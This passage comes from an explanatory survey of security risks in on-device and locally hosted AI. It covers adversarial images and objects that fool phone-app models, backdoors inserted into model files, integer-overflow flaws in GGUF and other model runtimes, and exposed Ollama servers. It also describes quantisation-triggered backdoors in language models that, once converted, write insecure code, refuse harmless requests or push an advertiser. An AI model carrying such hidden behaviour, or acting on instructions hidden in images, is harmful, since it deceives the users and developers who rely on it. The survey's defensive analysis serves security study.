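"Success" here means that the altered pictures could deceive the app without a person noticing the change, even if some of the pictures failed. Huang and Chen describe three such apps in detail. In the skin cancer app, 47 of 50 altered melanoma pictures got a wrong answer, and in one example the app told the user that they had healthy skin. In a traffic sign app, 38 of 50 altered stop signs fooled the model. An app that reads out the value of banknotes to blind people was wrong on 28 of 50, and took a 500-rupee note for a 2,000-rupee one. Most of the failed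 attacks among the 53 apps had practical causes. Some apps had no label file, and for rare tasks such as recognising prostate cancer there were too few public pictures to train on.

iPhones are also vulnerable to this approach. Huang and colleagues report that Hu and colleagues used the matching Android apps to craft attacks on Core ML models.

Developers can make their models harder to fool, usually through adversarial training, which means including adversarial examples in the training data. When Deng and colleagues tried this on 20 models from real apps, attack success fell by 37.5% on average, but most attacks still worked. They also found that attack success rates were 5 to 10% lower on quantised models. Few researchers have designed defences specifically for phones. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers, found that adversarial attacks made up about a third of the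 attack literature and that no defence paper addressed them.

### Altered objects in front of a camera

In most of these experiments, the researchers changed the pixel values in an image file. An attacker who can't access the victim's files has to change something the camera records. This is harder because the altered object has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, and the attacker controls only part of the scene. But the attacker doesn't need access to any device, and the same object can work against any camera that runs a vulnerable model.

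Wu and colleagues tried this on three commercial apps. For the first, which recognises hot dogs, they cut a knife out of a photo, made 50 versions in different sizes and rotations, and used gradients to find a tablecloth pattern that would make the app classify the knife as a hot dog in all of them. On this pattern, the app's confidence that the knife was a hot dog rose from 0.006 to 0.97. The second app, a navigation app by the Chinese company Sogou, detects road lanes. The researchers photographed a road from 20 camera positions and searched for a length and position of paper tape that the app would mistake for a lane marking. In the examples they show, the app missed a lane or misidentified its type. The third app scans receipts, and a faint background of dotted lines lowered its confidence from 0.99 to about 0.10 while leaving the text readable.

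Using many views of the same object is a sensible way to find a pattern that works from different angles. But the road results are based on detections in photographs rather than the behaviour of a moving car, and the app is a driver's aid on a phone. The results show that tape can confuse this model, but not how often a driver would encounter the effect at normal speed.

The evidence for two further apps is weaker. Deng and colleagues attacked Nexar, a dashcam app with about a million downloads, whose model recognises traffic lights. They used 50,000 queries to train an imitation of the model, then crafted ten pictures to fool the imitation. Eight of these also fooled the real model. They suggest that an attacker could put an adversarial red light or stop sign on the back of a car to mislead the driver behind, but they did not test this. In another app, they hid faces from a detector by pasting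 a 20-by-20-pixel patch onto them. They found five patched pictures that worked and say that someone could use such a patch physically, but the test doesn't show how a printed patch would perform on a real face.

Huang and Chen suggest that the same approach could extend to other edge devices, though they tested only phone apps. They point out that a small Linux computer can hold the model as an ordinary file, with no app around it, and that an attacker could recover a model from a microcontroller's program code.

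### Changing the model or the code around it

Someone who can replace the model on a victim's device no longer has to search for a weakness, because they can build one in.

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) adds a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it or knowing what it does. The attack inserts a second path from the model's input to its output, beside the original network. This path contains a small network, the trigger detector, which estimates the probability that a chosen object is in the picture. If the object is present, the altered model gives an answer the attacker chose in advance.

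Neural networks have no "if" instruction, so the switch between the two answers has to consist of ordinary arithmetic. Let f(x) be the original model's answer to picture x, and t the attacker's answer. The added path produces a number m that is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and the output becomes

m × t + (1 − m) × f(x).

The first term is zero and the user gets the normal answer unless the trigger is present, in which case the second term is zero and the user gets the attacker's answer.

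Li and colleagues trained each detector on five photos of its trigger, pasted into thousands of public pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. To test the detectors, they asked 30 people to take photos indoors, outdoors and of faces, with and without trigger objects. Photos taken with real cameras test physical conditions better than patterns pasted into image files. The best trigger was an alert icon on a phone screen, which the detector found in 89.3% of the photos that contained it. The 93.5% success rate in the abstract is the detector's overall accuracy, which also counts photos without the trigger. Less distinctive triggers were detected less often, at 73.2% for a face mask and 58.1% for a handwritten letter T.

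The backdoor is hard to notice in use. In five standard models, it added less than two milliseconds to each answer and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 116 Android apps with TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite models by replacing the models and repackaging the apps. In 54 cases (47%), the altered app ran normally without crashing, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. Of the 62 failures, 34 apps detected or resisted repackaging. The researchers' tool could not decode the models of another 18, and the last ten used types of input or data that it did not support. Checks against repackaging were the only effective protection the researchers found, and they considered the other failures easy to fix.

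This kind of payload changes the model's structure, so anyone who compares the altered model with the original can see the extra path. Huang and colleagues describe later methods that hide the change better. MalModel conceals malicious code among the model's weights. BARWM leaves the structure alone and uses invisible triggers that differ from picture to picture. That makes the backdoor harder to find, but the attacker would also need to alter the victim's image data, because they can't hold an invisible pattern up to a camera as they could an alert icon. Other researchers have built backdoors that stay dormant until a developer quantises the model.

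An attacker can also alter the weights directly. In the linear example above, the attacker changed 150,528 pixel values to lower one picture's score by 1.18. Subtracting 1.18 from the model's output lowers every picture's score by the same amount, without any change to the victim's photos. But this would also spoil many normal answers, and the developer or users might notice. TYPHON, which Huang and colleagues call the first practical attack of this type on phone models, is more selective. It rebuilds the read-only model in an editable form, calculates new values for chosen weights without any training, and leaves ordinary inputs largely unaffected. It can make the model less accurate or give it a backdoor. Finding the right weights is hard because a network has a great many and each affects many answers.

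An attacker can also leave the model untouched and alter the code that prepares its input, as Sang and colleagues did in the repackaging attack described in the 2026 survey. Wu and colleagues showed with an object detector that wrong resizing alone can ruin a model's answer. The altered code can also slow the app down. A check on the model file would not detect this attack because the file is unchanged, but a check on the whole app could. Few developers check even the model file. In 568 apps with models, Deng and colleagues found three cases in which the app verified its model's integrity.

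### Getting the attack to the victim

Huang and colleagues' general objection to this research is that adversarial attacks that depend on altering inputs or repackaging apps are impractical and detectable once the app is on people's phones, because having the model gives the attacker no control over the victim's inputs or the victim's copy of the model. Their objection carries extra weight because Yujin Huang also co-wrote Smart App Attack.

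The experiments mostly bear this out. In each case, the researchers supplied the delivery themselves:

| Attack | What has to reach the victim | What the experiment showed |
|---|---|---|
| REOM (Zhou and colleagues) | An altered picture | Altered pictures fooled the researchers' own copies of the models |
| Smart App Attack (Huang and Chen) | An altered picture | Altered pictures fooled apps that the researchers ran themselves |
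| Traffic light attack (Deng and colleagues) | An altered light or sign in the camera's view | Altered pictures fooled the model; no test on a road |
| Tablecloth, tape and receipt (Wu and colleagues) | The altered object in the camera's view | The objects fooled the models in scenes the researchers had chosen |
| DeepPayload (Li and colleagues) | An altered app or model file, then a trigger in view | Altered apps ran, and real photos set off the detector; no delivery to another person's phone |
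| TYPHON | An altered model file | Altered weights changed the answers; the survey describes no delivery |
| Altered preprocessing | A repackaged app | Repackaged apps gave worse or slower answers; the survey describes no delivery |

The objection is strongest for apps like the skin cancer app, where an attacker would have to alter the patient's photo inside the phone. Anyone who can do that already has some access to the phone, and could probably change the displayed result more easily than the photo.

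It is much weaker if the input comes from someone else. Deng and colleagues found the same detector for sexual images in 19 social and video apps, including one with more than ten million installations. Such an app can use the detector to check pictures as they arrive, so a stranger can deliver an adversarial picture by sending a message. In the experiment, the researchers made the detector flag a harmless picture of a dog. They did not show the more worrying reverse, an explicit picture passing as harmless, and they did not send anything to another user. Traffic sign and lane detectors are similarly exposed, because anyone can put an object beside a road.

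In face and identity checks, the attacker may be the person using the app. They hold the phone and choose what its camera records, and can use that control to try to pass as somebody else. Criminals have used false camera feeds against such checks.

Attacks that need a repackaged app are hard to deliver. Android blocks updates signed with a different key from the original's, so an attacker can't replace the copy a victim already has. The victim would have to install the altered version as a new app, probably from outside the official store. An attacker who can persuade someone to do that can get in with ordinary malicious code and doesn't need a backdoored model. The backdoored model is easier to conceal, however, because a reviewer would find nothing wrong in the app's code and the altered behaviour appears only when the trigger is present.

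Li and colleagues name two ways to replace a model without repackaging the app. If the app keeps its model in storage shared with other apps, a malicious app on the same phone could find and overwrite the file. Android has made this harder since version 11 by restricting apps' access to each other's files. If the app downloads its model after installation and doesn't check the file it receives, an attacker who controls the network connection could substitute a different one. The researchers tested neither method because they could not do so across many apps.

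## Can a downloaded model file compromise the device that loads it?

A downloaded model file can cause harm in two ways. A malformed file can exploit a bug in the runtime and let an attacker run code on the device, which gives them a foothold there. A well-formed file can load and work normally but contain hidden behaviour that the attacker trained into it. This behaviour only gives the attacker influence over the model's answers, which is most dangerous if the model checks faces, writes code or controls other programs.

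Neither attack has the delivery problem that limits most attacks with copied models, because the victims download the file themselves.

### How a false size corrupts memory

A model file begins with a header that describes its contents. In a GGUF file, the header gives the number of tensors and the shape and data type of each. The runtime multiplies these figures to calculate how much memory to reserve, then copies the weights into that memory. If the runtime doesn't check the figures, whoever made the file controls how much memory is reserved.

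The usual mistake is an integer overflow. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a 16-bit counter can only hold values from 0 to 65,535. Adding one more takes it back to 0, like a car's mileage counter. Suppose a file declares a tensor with 4 rows of 16,385 weights, each one byte long. The tensor needs

4 × 16,385 = 65,540 bytes,

but the counter holds only 65,540 − 65,536 = 4. The runtime reserves four bytes. If it then copies in all the weights, 65,536 bytes of the attacker's data land in memory that the program was using for something else.

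That memory may contain the address of the code the program will run next. Overwriting that address carelessly usually just crashes the program, but a skilled attacker may be able to make the program run code of their choice. Operating systems make this harder by loading programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker often needs a second flaw that reveals an address.

Real runtimes use larger counters. A 64-bit counter wraps around at about 18 billion billion bytes. The malicious file can still be small, because the attacker only has to write huge dimensions in the header.

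### The llama.cpp flaws of 2025 and 2026

Flaws in llama.cpp can affect many products, because Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and some Android apps use it. It is written in C and C++, languages in which programmers manage memory largely by hand.

An integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF reader became public in July 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, notes that a malicious file could make the program read or write outside the memory it had reserved. The developers fixed the flaw but missed some parts of the same source file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could still make the program reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes past the end of it. That entry was published on 12 March 2026, and build b8146 contains the fix.

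Another overflow became public later that month. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) gives the example of a tensor that should need exabytes (billions of gigabytes), but whose size the program calculates as 4 megabytes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept for this flaw, but no active exploitation. In October, a forecasting system estimated about a 0.5% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days.

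The severity ratings depend on assumptions about how the file arrives. The flaw in the 2025 entry is rated 8.9 out of 10 on the assumption that it can be reached over a network without any action by a user, which fits a service that automatically loads models its customers upload. The exabyte flaw got 7.8 on the assumption that somebody has to open the file locally, as a person who downloads a model would.

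Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to a security mailing list in May 2026, lists six weaknesses in the main C++ GGUF reader and the Python version. The most serious is a missing upper limit on the alignment value, which sets the spacing of data in the file. On 32-bit systems this can cause an overflow that sends the reader to the wrong place in the file. Most of the others seem more likely to crash a program than to give an attacker control of it. For example, the limits on text length and list length are so high that a file could in theory make the program request an exabyte of memory. The person who posted the advisory chose the severity ratings and published it on the day of the discovery, so the developers had little chance to confirm or dispute it.

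Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp (*Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, 2026). Five were still unpatched on 1 June, when the pair last checked before publishing in August.

At least four of the ten flaws can be exploited without a malicious model, and all four are unpatched. Two are in the web server that comes with llama.cpp. A third, in a function that reserves memory for batches of text, depends on values the calling app supplies. The fourth affects how saved sessions are restored, and according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), the attacker needs permission to write to the folder where the server keeps them. The count of five unpatched flaws is therefore better evidence of slow repairs than of danger from downloads.

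The repairs were slow partly because the project closed reports without fixing the flaws. Tokarev and Itach sent their first report in July 2025, and the project closed it in January 2026. It later closed a report on the server flaws too. The researchers eventually published their own patches for the five flaws.

They also found a flaw in the Android binding, the code that lets an Android app call the C++ library. It is a common type of bug called use-after-free, in which one part of a program frees memory that another part is still using. The system can then reuse that memory for other data, which the second part treats as its own. In a chat app, this could happen if the user closes a conversation while the model is still generating an answer. If an attacker can influence the new data, they may be able to take control of the app. Tokarev and Itach report running code with the app's permissions,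 which would be enough to read its private files. The attack depends on timing and on getting suitable data into the app, so it is harder than persuading someone to open a file.

### The same mistake in other runtimes

Other runtimes have had very similar flaws. One in ExecuTorch, the PyTorch project's runtime for phones and other small devices, closely matches the 16-bit example. Averlon's *CVE-2025-54952* describes an integer overflow that makes the program reserve less memory than expected when it loads a model, and rates it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2025-54949* describes another memory overflow that can occur when ExecuTorch loads a model.

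LiteRT had such flaws when it was still called TensorFlow Lite. The vulnerability catalogue AVID lists one from 2021, in which a size calculation overflowed and became negative, and another from 2022, an overflow in the code for looking up values in a table. Other software that reads the same format can have similar flaws of its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42627* (2026) describes one in Arm NN, a library for running neural networks on Arm processors. The library multiplied tensor dimensions with 32-bit numbers without checking for overflow, so a malicious .tflite file could make it read past the end of its memory. Samsung's on-device engine, ONE, also had an overflow when calculating the size of a tensor copy, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-41666*.

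Recent releases of ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running ONNX models, fix various memory errors. One release, *pypi onnxruntime 1.24.3*, includes a fix for malicious adapter files. An adapter therefore needs the same care as a full model. A later release, *pypi onnxruntime 1.25.0*, began checking the size of a tensor's data before reserving memory for it.

ONNX files pose another risk because they can refer to other files for their weights. ONNX's *External Data Security* warns that an attacker could use a file-system link to point such a reference to a sensitive file, which the software would then read or overwrite. The attack works if the program follows the reference without checking where it leads, even without a memory error.

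An older, milder flaw affected Apple's Core ML. Zero Day Initiative's *Apple macOS CoreML MLMODEL File Parsing Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2022) describes a model file that could make a Mac reveal data from memory. The flaw scored only 3.3 out of 10 for severity because an attacker would need to combine it with other flaws to run code.

### Why old copies stay vulnerable

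A fix in llama.cpp reaches a phone only after the developer rebuilds the app and the user updates it. An abandoned app never gets the fix. Users can't easily tell which version of a runtime an app contains, so they may not know they are exposed.

llama.cpp also changes quickly. The build that Tokarev and Itach checked in June 2026 was numbered about 1,300 higher than the one that fixed the March overflow. A developer who settled on an older build for stability has to move across many unrelated changes to get one security fix, or copy the fix over by hand.

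Copied source code is even harder to fix. Tokarev and Itach found that dozens of projects had copied llama.cpp's official Android sample, which contained the use-after-free flaw. The llama.cpp developers replaced that code in December 2025, but the change did not reach projects that had their own copies. The replacement is also only a partial fix, because other C++ code in the same app can still trigger the problem.

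Even organisations that specialise in distributing software can fall behind in assessing vulnerabilities. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) lists the llama.cpp packages in two versions of this Linux system as "Needs evaluation", meaning that nobody has established whether they are affected. Support for a third version ended before anyone assessed it. For ExecuTorch, GCVE's *GHSA-9m39-3mf3-xwch* (2025) gives 0.7.0 as the first fixed version, so an app with an earlier copy remains vulnerable even if the user installed the app recently.

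### Backdoors that appear after rounding

A backdoor in a model can work without any flaw in the runtime, because the file is valid and the weights are ordinary numbers. Testing the downloaded model can miss the backdoor, since some backdoors only appear after the developer quantises the model to make it smaller.

These attacks work because many different weights round to the same number. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11. An attacker can choose between such values to change how the full-precision model behaves without changing the rounded model.

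Ma and colleagues first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, so that a small white square in the corner of a picture made it give the attacker's answer. They then retrained it to ignore the square, but kept the scale fixed and let each scaled weight move by no more than 0.5. A scaled weight that started at 11.0 would stay between 10.5 and 11.5 and still round to 11. The retraining removed the backdoor from the full-precision model, but converting that model to 8-bit weights with TensorFlow Lite brought it back.

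The researchers tested three network designs on handwritten digits, everyday objects and German traffic signs. The white square produced the attacker's answer in 0.22 to 1.04% of cases before conversion, about the rate of ordinary mistakes, and in 98.79 to 100% of cases after conversion. On normal pictures, the converted models' accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of clean models' accuracy, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The method also worked with PyTorch Mobile.

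Detectors didn't reliably find the backdoor even after conversion. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that pushes any picture towards the same answer, flagged four of the nine converted models. Two other detectors failed on converted models, and Ma and colleagues say this is because those detectors were designed for full-precision weights. A fourth, STRIP, could separate pictures with the square from clean ones in the converted model the paper illustrates, but not in that model's full-precision version.

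The researchers reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that adjusting the software couldn't fix the problem, because rounding itself causes it.

The experiments used small pictures with a square pasted in digitally, so they don't show how well a physical trigger would work in front of a camera. Huang and colleagues class this as an attack on both the model and its input, since the attacker has to supply the model and later get the trigger into a picture. Supplying the model may be the easier step, because a developer who converts it and builds it into an app delivers the backdoor to every user.

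### Language models in GGUF format

The same idea works on language models, and the attacker doesn't need a trigger in the input because the conversion switches on the bad behaviour. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked nine GGUF formats that use roughly 2 to 6 bits per weight.

These formats are harder to attack than simple rounding. The converter handles weights in groups and searches for the scaling that gives each group the smallest error. Changing one weight can therefore affect how its neighbours round, so the attacker can't calculate exactly how far each weight may safely move. Egashira and colleagues approximated these limits. They trained a malicious model, converted it, and compared each weight with its converted value. When they retrained the full-precision model to behave well, they let each weight move only towards that value. For example, a weight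 of 0.43 that became 0.40 could move anywhere between the two.

They also froze the weights that most influenced the shared scaling, which turned out to be essential. In one test they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, to mention McDonald's in its answers. With 5-bit weights, it did so in 84.6% of answers when they had frozen those weights and 1.7% when they had frozen nothing.

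The results for the same model in a common 4-bit format were:

| Measure | Clean model | Attacked model before conversion | Attacked model after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

Before conversion, the attacked model wrote safer code than the clean one, so it would have looked like the better choice in a security test.

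An attacker doesn't have to know which of the nine formats a user will pick. When Egashira and colleagues targeted all nine at once, the share of safe code after conversion ranged from 11.3% to 44.4%. The 88.7-point drop in their abstract is for the most vulnerable format. The attack worked less well with other conversion methods. On a smaller model, it still produced unsafe code with two of those methods, but the McDonald's answers almost disappeared.

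Later work extends the threat to other situations. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers an organisation that approves a model at full precision and then lets users convert it on their own hardware, so nobody tests the version in use. *AGENTQ* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, where a bad output can become an action. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter, leaves the trusted base model unchanged, and does not know how the victim will quantise it.

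### Public hubs and model updates

Most people who run a language model at home download a copy that someone else, often a volunteer, has already converted, because conversion takes time and computing power. Egashira and colleagues counted more than 70,000 models in the GGUF formats they studied on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. In the attack they describe, the original publisher is malicious but the volunteer is honest. The volunteer converts the model, unknowingly activates the bad behaviour and uploads the result under their own name. A user who has good reason to trust that volunteer still gets a malicious model.

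Researchers built the quantisation backdoors above for their own experiments, but attackers have uploaded models to Hugging Face that run malicious code when loaded. The security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred in early 2024. Many such attacks use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so they don't need an overflow. They mainly threaten developers' computers, including those used to build phone apps, because phone runtimes generally use other formats.

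Software that downloads models can make a hub more dangerous by hiding warnings. ONNX's download function warns users about models from unofficial sources, but NVD's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) reports that one setting turned off both the warnings and the confirmation prompt. A developer could use that setting to reduce a program's output without realizing that it also removes the protection.

Attackers can also get in through updates if an app downloads its model without checking it. An encrypted connection protects against a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, but not against someone who has broken into the developer's server or storage account. There is little evidence for this route. DeepPayload names it without testing it, and the fact that few apps verify their models doesn't show that anyone has swapped one.

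### What the defences can stop

Bounds checks are the most direct way to prevent overflows. In the 16-bit example, the runtime could divide 65,535 by 16,385 before multiplying. The result is slightly less than 4, so at most three rows fit, and the runtime should reject a file that declares four. It can also compare the declared size with the file's actual length. These checks take little computing time, but programmers have to add them everywhere the software uses a number from the file. The March 2026 flaw existed because the 2025 fix missed some of those places.

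A sandbox limits the damage if a check is missing. The app loads the model in a separate process that can't open other files or use the network, so an attacker who takes over that process gains little. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, recommends containers or virtual machines. Phones already isolate apps from one another, but an attacker who gets in through the runtime can still reach whatever the app can, including its private files and anything the user has given it permission to use. A stricter sandbox inside the app would help, though the model may still need access to the accelerator and its driver, which can also have flaws. A sandbox can't stop a backdoored model from giving a wrong answer, because the model's output has to reach the app.

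Safe formats prevent pickle attacks because they contain only data, so loading a file never deliberately runs code from it. GGUF is one of these formats, but software that reads it has still had several serious flaws.

The publisher signs a model file with a private key, and the app checks the signature with the matching public key. This protects updates well if the attacker doesn't have the private key. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher is honest. Conversion also changes the file, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches the smaller copy that most people download. The volunteer who converted the file can sign the new copy, but in the attack on GGUF the volunteer doesn't know that anything is wrong.

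To reduce the risk of quantisation backdoors, Ma and colleagues recommend that developers test the converted model as well as the original. Developers can also add a little random noise to the weights before conversion, which pushes some weights across a rounding boundary and disrupts the pattern the attacker prepared. Both research groups found that noise could remove the hidden behaviour, but Egashira and colleagues had to find the right amount for each model by trial and error. A noise level that worked well for a model with three billion weights noticeably damaged the one with eight billion, which needed only a tenth as much.

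## How are local model servers and AI in networks reached from outside?

Local model servers are normally closed to outsiders. Ollama, one of the most popular, accepts connections only from programs on the same computer unless the server's owner changes a setting. Many owners change it without adding a password, which may let anyone on the internet use the server. An attacker who finds an exposed server doesn't have to persuade anyone to load a malicious file.

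Two other kinds of AI are open to outsiders by design. Chrome lets websites run a language model stored on the visitor's computer. Some mobile networks run control apps from several companies side by side, so a malicious app can alter the data that another app's model reads.

### How a private server becomes public

A computer connects to networks through interfaces, such as Wi-Fi or a wired port. It also has an internal interface, called loopback, that carries messages only between programs on the same machine. According to Ollama's documentation, the Ollama model server uses loopback by default, at the address 127.0.0.1. This lets a chat program on the same computer connect to the server, but not a phone on the same Wi-Fi network.

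Someone who wants to use the model from that phone has to change the address. A common choice, 0.0.0.0, makes the server accept connections on every interface. A rented cloud server usually has a public internet address, so strangers can then connect at once unless a firewall blocks them. A home router normally blocks unrequested connections from the internet, so only devices on the home network can reach the server unless the owner also changes the router's settings.

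Ollama doesn't require a password or key to connect. Elastic's detection rule for company computers, *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, therefore flags any connection from outside as possible initial access.

The same open interface that lets strangers ask a model questions also lets them download new models onto the machine, delete existing ones and create a model with their own instructions, according to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* on the security blog insecurestack. The blog's author confirmed on a private server that deletion worked without a login. An attacker could change the answers that the owner's apps receive by deleting a model and creating another under the same name, and the owner might not notice.

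### Why the counts range from 1,139 to 300,000

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 200. Much of the difference comes from how people counted, as two studies from September 2025 show.

Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for machines with Ollama's name in their replies on its default port, the numbered channel that the program normally uses. The researchers found 1,139. They then sent each server a simple test question, and 214 (18.8%) answered. The others were reachable but had no model running. Cisco acknowledged that the method misses servers that Shodan hasn't indexed, that use another port or that hide the program's name.

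In the same month, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported 21,100 Ollama hosts in a single day. Censys, a company that maps the internet, scans all 65,535 ports, and it found over a quarter of the servers on ports other than Ollama's default. More than half of the hosts were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of the hosts there offered at least 49 services, which is unusual for a machine used to run a model. Censys suspected that many were honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to attract and record attacks. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

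Even after this correction, Censys had found nine times as many servers as Cisco. It also sent each server one question about its purpose and one about its prompt. About 1,500 servers, or roughly one in seven, responded to at least one, which is fairly close to Cisco's one in five.

The much larger figure in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, is a running total. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with Censys and counted 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, not all of them online at the same time. Of these hosts, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the 7.23 million observations. If the researchers identified hosts by internet address, they would also have counted a home computer again whenever its address changed.

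The observations average about 24,700 a day. If the scanner recorded each host about once a day, about that many hosts would be online on a typical day, which is close to the 21,100 in Censys's snapshot. The two studies would then agree, although one headline figure is eight times the other.

In April 2026, the blog insecurestack repeated Cisco's Shodan search and found over 25,000 servers, 22 times as many as Cisco had. insecurestack accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but argues that this can't explain the whole rise. The improvement may still explain most of it, because Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in September 2025, without removing decoys. A count of 25,000 would be only about 18% higher, though the two counts come from different scanners.

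The highest figure, about 300,000, comes from Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning about the memory leak described below. Cyera gives no method, so readers can't tell whether the figure is a snapshot, a total over time or an extrapolation. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* repeats the figure but isn't independent support for it.

| Source | Time covered | How it found hosts | Hosts | What it asked of them |
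|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan's index, default port | 1,139 | A test question; 214 answered |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Scan of all ports | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys | Two test questions; about 1,500 answered at least one |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Repeated scans | 175,108 | A description of their models; no test question reported |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan's index | Over 25,000 | In a sample of 254 in the EU, which models were in use |
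| Cyera | Not stated | Not stated | About 300,000 | Not stated |

The counts with a stated method suggest that between 10,000 and 25,000 real servers were open at any one time. In insecurestack's sample, only 8 to 12% had a model loaded in memory and ready to use when checked. A server with no model loaded is still exposed, because a stranger can download and run a model on it.

The scans also show that moving a server to an unusual port is weak protection. Cisco recommends changing the port and removing the program's name from replies, which would hide a server from a search like Cisco's own, but Censys still found such servers. It is more reliable to return the server to its local-only setting, or to put it behind a private network connection (VPN) or a proxy that checks each visitor's credentials.

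### How many are on home networks

When SentinelLABS grouped the hosts by type of network, 56% were on fixed-access telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts by type of infrastructure, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. Neither figure is the share of hosts in homes, because telecom companies also connect offices and the researchers could not classify 16 to 19% of the hosts.

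The home machines tended to store more models than other hosts but were less likely to be running one when the scanner checked, as one would expect of computers that people switch off.

An exposed server in a home is harder for outsiders to deal with than one in the cloud, where the hosting company can warn its customer or shut the server down. A security team that finds an exposed home server may be unable to identify the owner and has no authority to disconnect it. Websites also tend to trust traffic from home connections, so an attacker who can make such a server contact other sites could pass as an ordinary household.

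### From access to a model to access to other systems

A model on its own only produces text, so a stranger who reaches one can use the owner's hardware and electricity for free, for example to write spam, but doesn't gain access to the owner's files. The server software is a separate risk because an open server accepts model files from visitors. If the code that reads those files has a flaw, like those in llama.cpp, an attacker can exploit it without the owner downloading anything.

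The danger increases if the model has tools. In tool calling, software gives the model a list of functions it may request, such as searching a folder or sending an email. The model returns a function's name and the values to use, and the software runs the function with the owner's permissions.

Suppose a small company connects a model to its project documents. When an employee asks for a summary of next year's plans, the model requests a search and the software returns the relevant pages. If the company exposes this assistant to the internet without a login, a stranger can ask for the same summary. SentinelLABS also gives the example of asking which API keys appear in the company's code. The stranger doesn't need to break into the file server, because the assistant already has permission to read it.

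Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study reported support for tool calling, and the researchers consider this combination of tools and open access the most serious risk they found. The figure counts hosts with a model that can write requests to call a tool, whether or not any documents or programs were connected. Usually, the program that sends the prompt also runs the tool, so a stranger who connects directly to the model server would receive only the text of a request and could not reach the owner's documents.

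The number of hosts that give access to something valuable is therefore unknown. But SentinelLABS saw pairs of models that people often combine to search documents, which suggests that some hosts were part of a document-search system. It also found that 22% of hosts could process images. An attacker might target those without connecting to the server, by hiding instructions in a picture that the owner's assistant later processes.

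### The Ollama memory leak of 2026

A flaw in Ollama (CVE-2026-7482) let strangers read parts of the server's memory. Cyera's researchers discovered the flaw, and the company published a warning on 5 May 2026 under the name Bleeding Llama, rating the severity 9.1 out of 10.

The cause is another false size in a GGUF file. Ollama can convert an uploaded model into a smaller format. If the file declares a tensor much larger than the data it contains, a vulnerable version reads past the end of the data and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model. The attacker then uses Ollama's normal feature for sharing models to send the new model to a computer they control. The flaw lets the attacker read memory but not overwrite it.

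That memory can hold users' questions, the model's answers, the system prompts that tell the model how to behave, and environment variables, which are settings that often include API keys. If programmers connect a coding assistant to Ollama, the assistant also sends file contents and tool results through the server, where they can leak, according to Cyera's Dor Attias, quoted in The Hacker News.

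An attacker who finds a working API key in a leak of this kind can use it to log in to another service, a technique MITRE would class as Valid Accounts.

The attacker needed no login because Ollama's ordinary functions let anyone who can connect upload a model, convert it and send it elsewhere. Without a login, Ollama relied on its default of accepting only local connections to keep strangers out. Cyera says that Ollama accepts connections on all interfaces by default, which would put far more installations at risk, but Ollama's documentation, Elastic and SentinelLABS contradict this.

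Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* reports that version 0.17.1, released on 25 February 2026, fixed the flaw, but that the release notes did not describe the change as a security fix. Owners therefore had no special reason to update during the ten weeks before Cyera's warning, while anyone who studied the changes could have worked out the flaw. Updating can't undo an earlier leak. Cyera advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to replace the keys and passwords on it.

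Ollama's Windows updater had two separate flaws that the local-only setting doesn't protect against, because the program contacts an outside server for updates. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security company Striga found that the Windows version, unlike the Mac version, did not check an update's signature before installing it. The second flaw let an update place a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login. An attacker who controlled the reply to the update request could combine the two flaws to run code each time the user logged in.

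Controlling that reply is difficult, so this attack is much harder than connecting to an open server. Striga reported the flaws in January 2026 and published them after 90 days, when they were still unpatched. The Hacker News repeated the advice to turn off automatic updates, but users who did so had to manually install fixes like the one for the memory leak.

### The model built into Chrome

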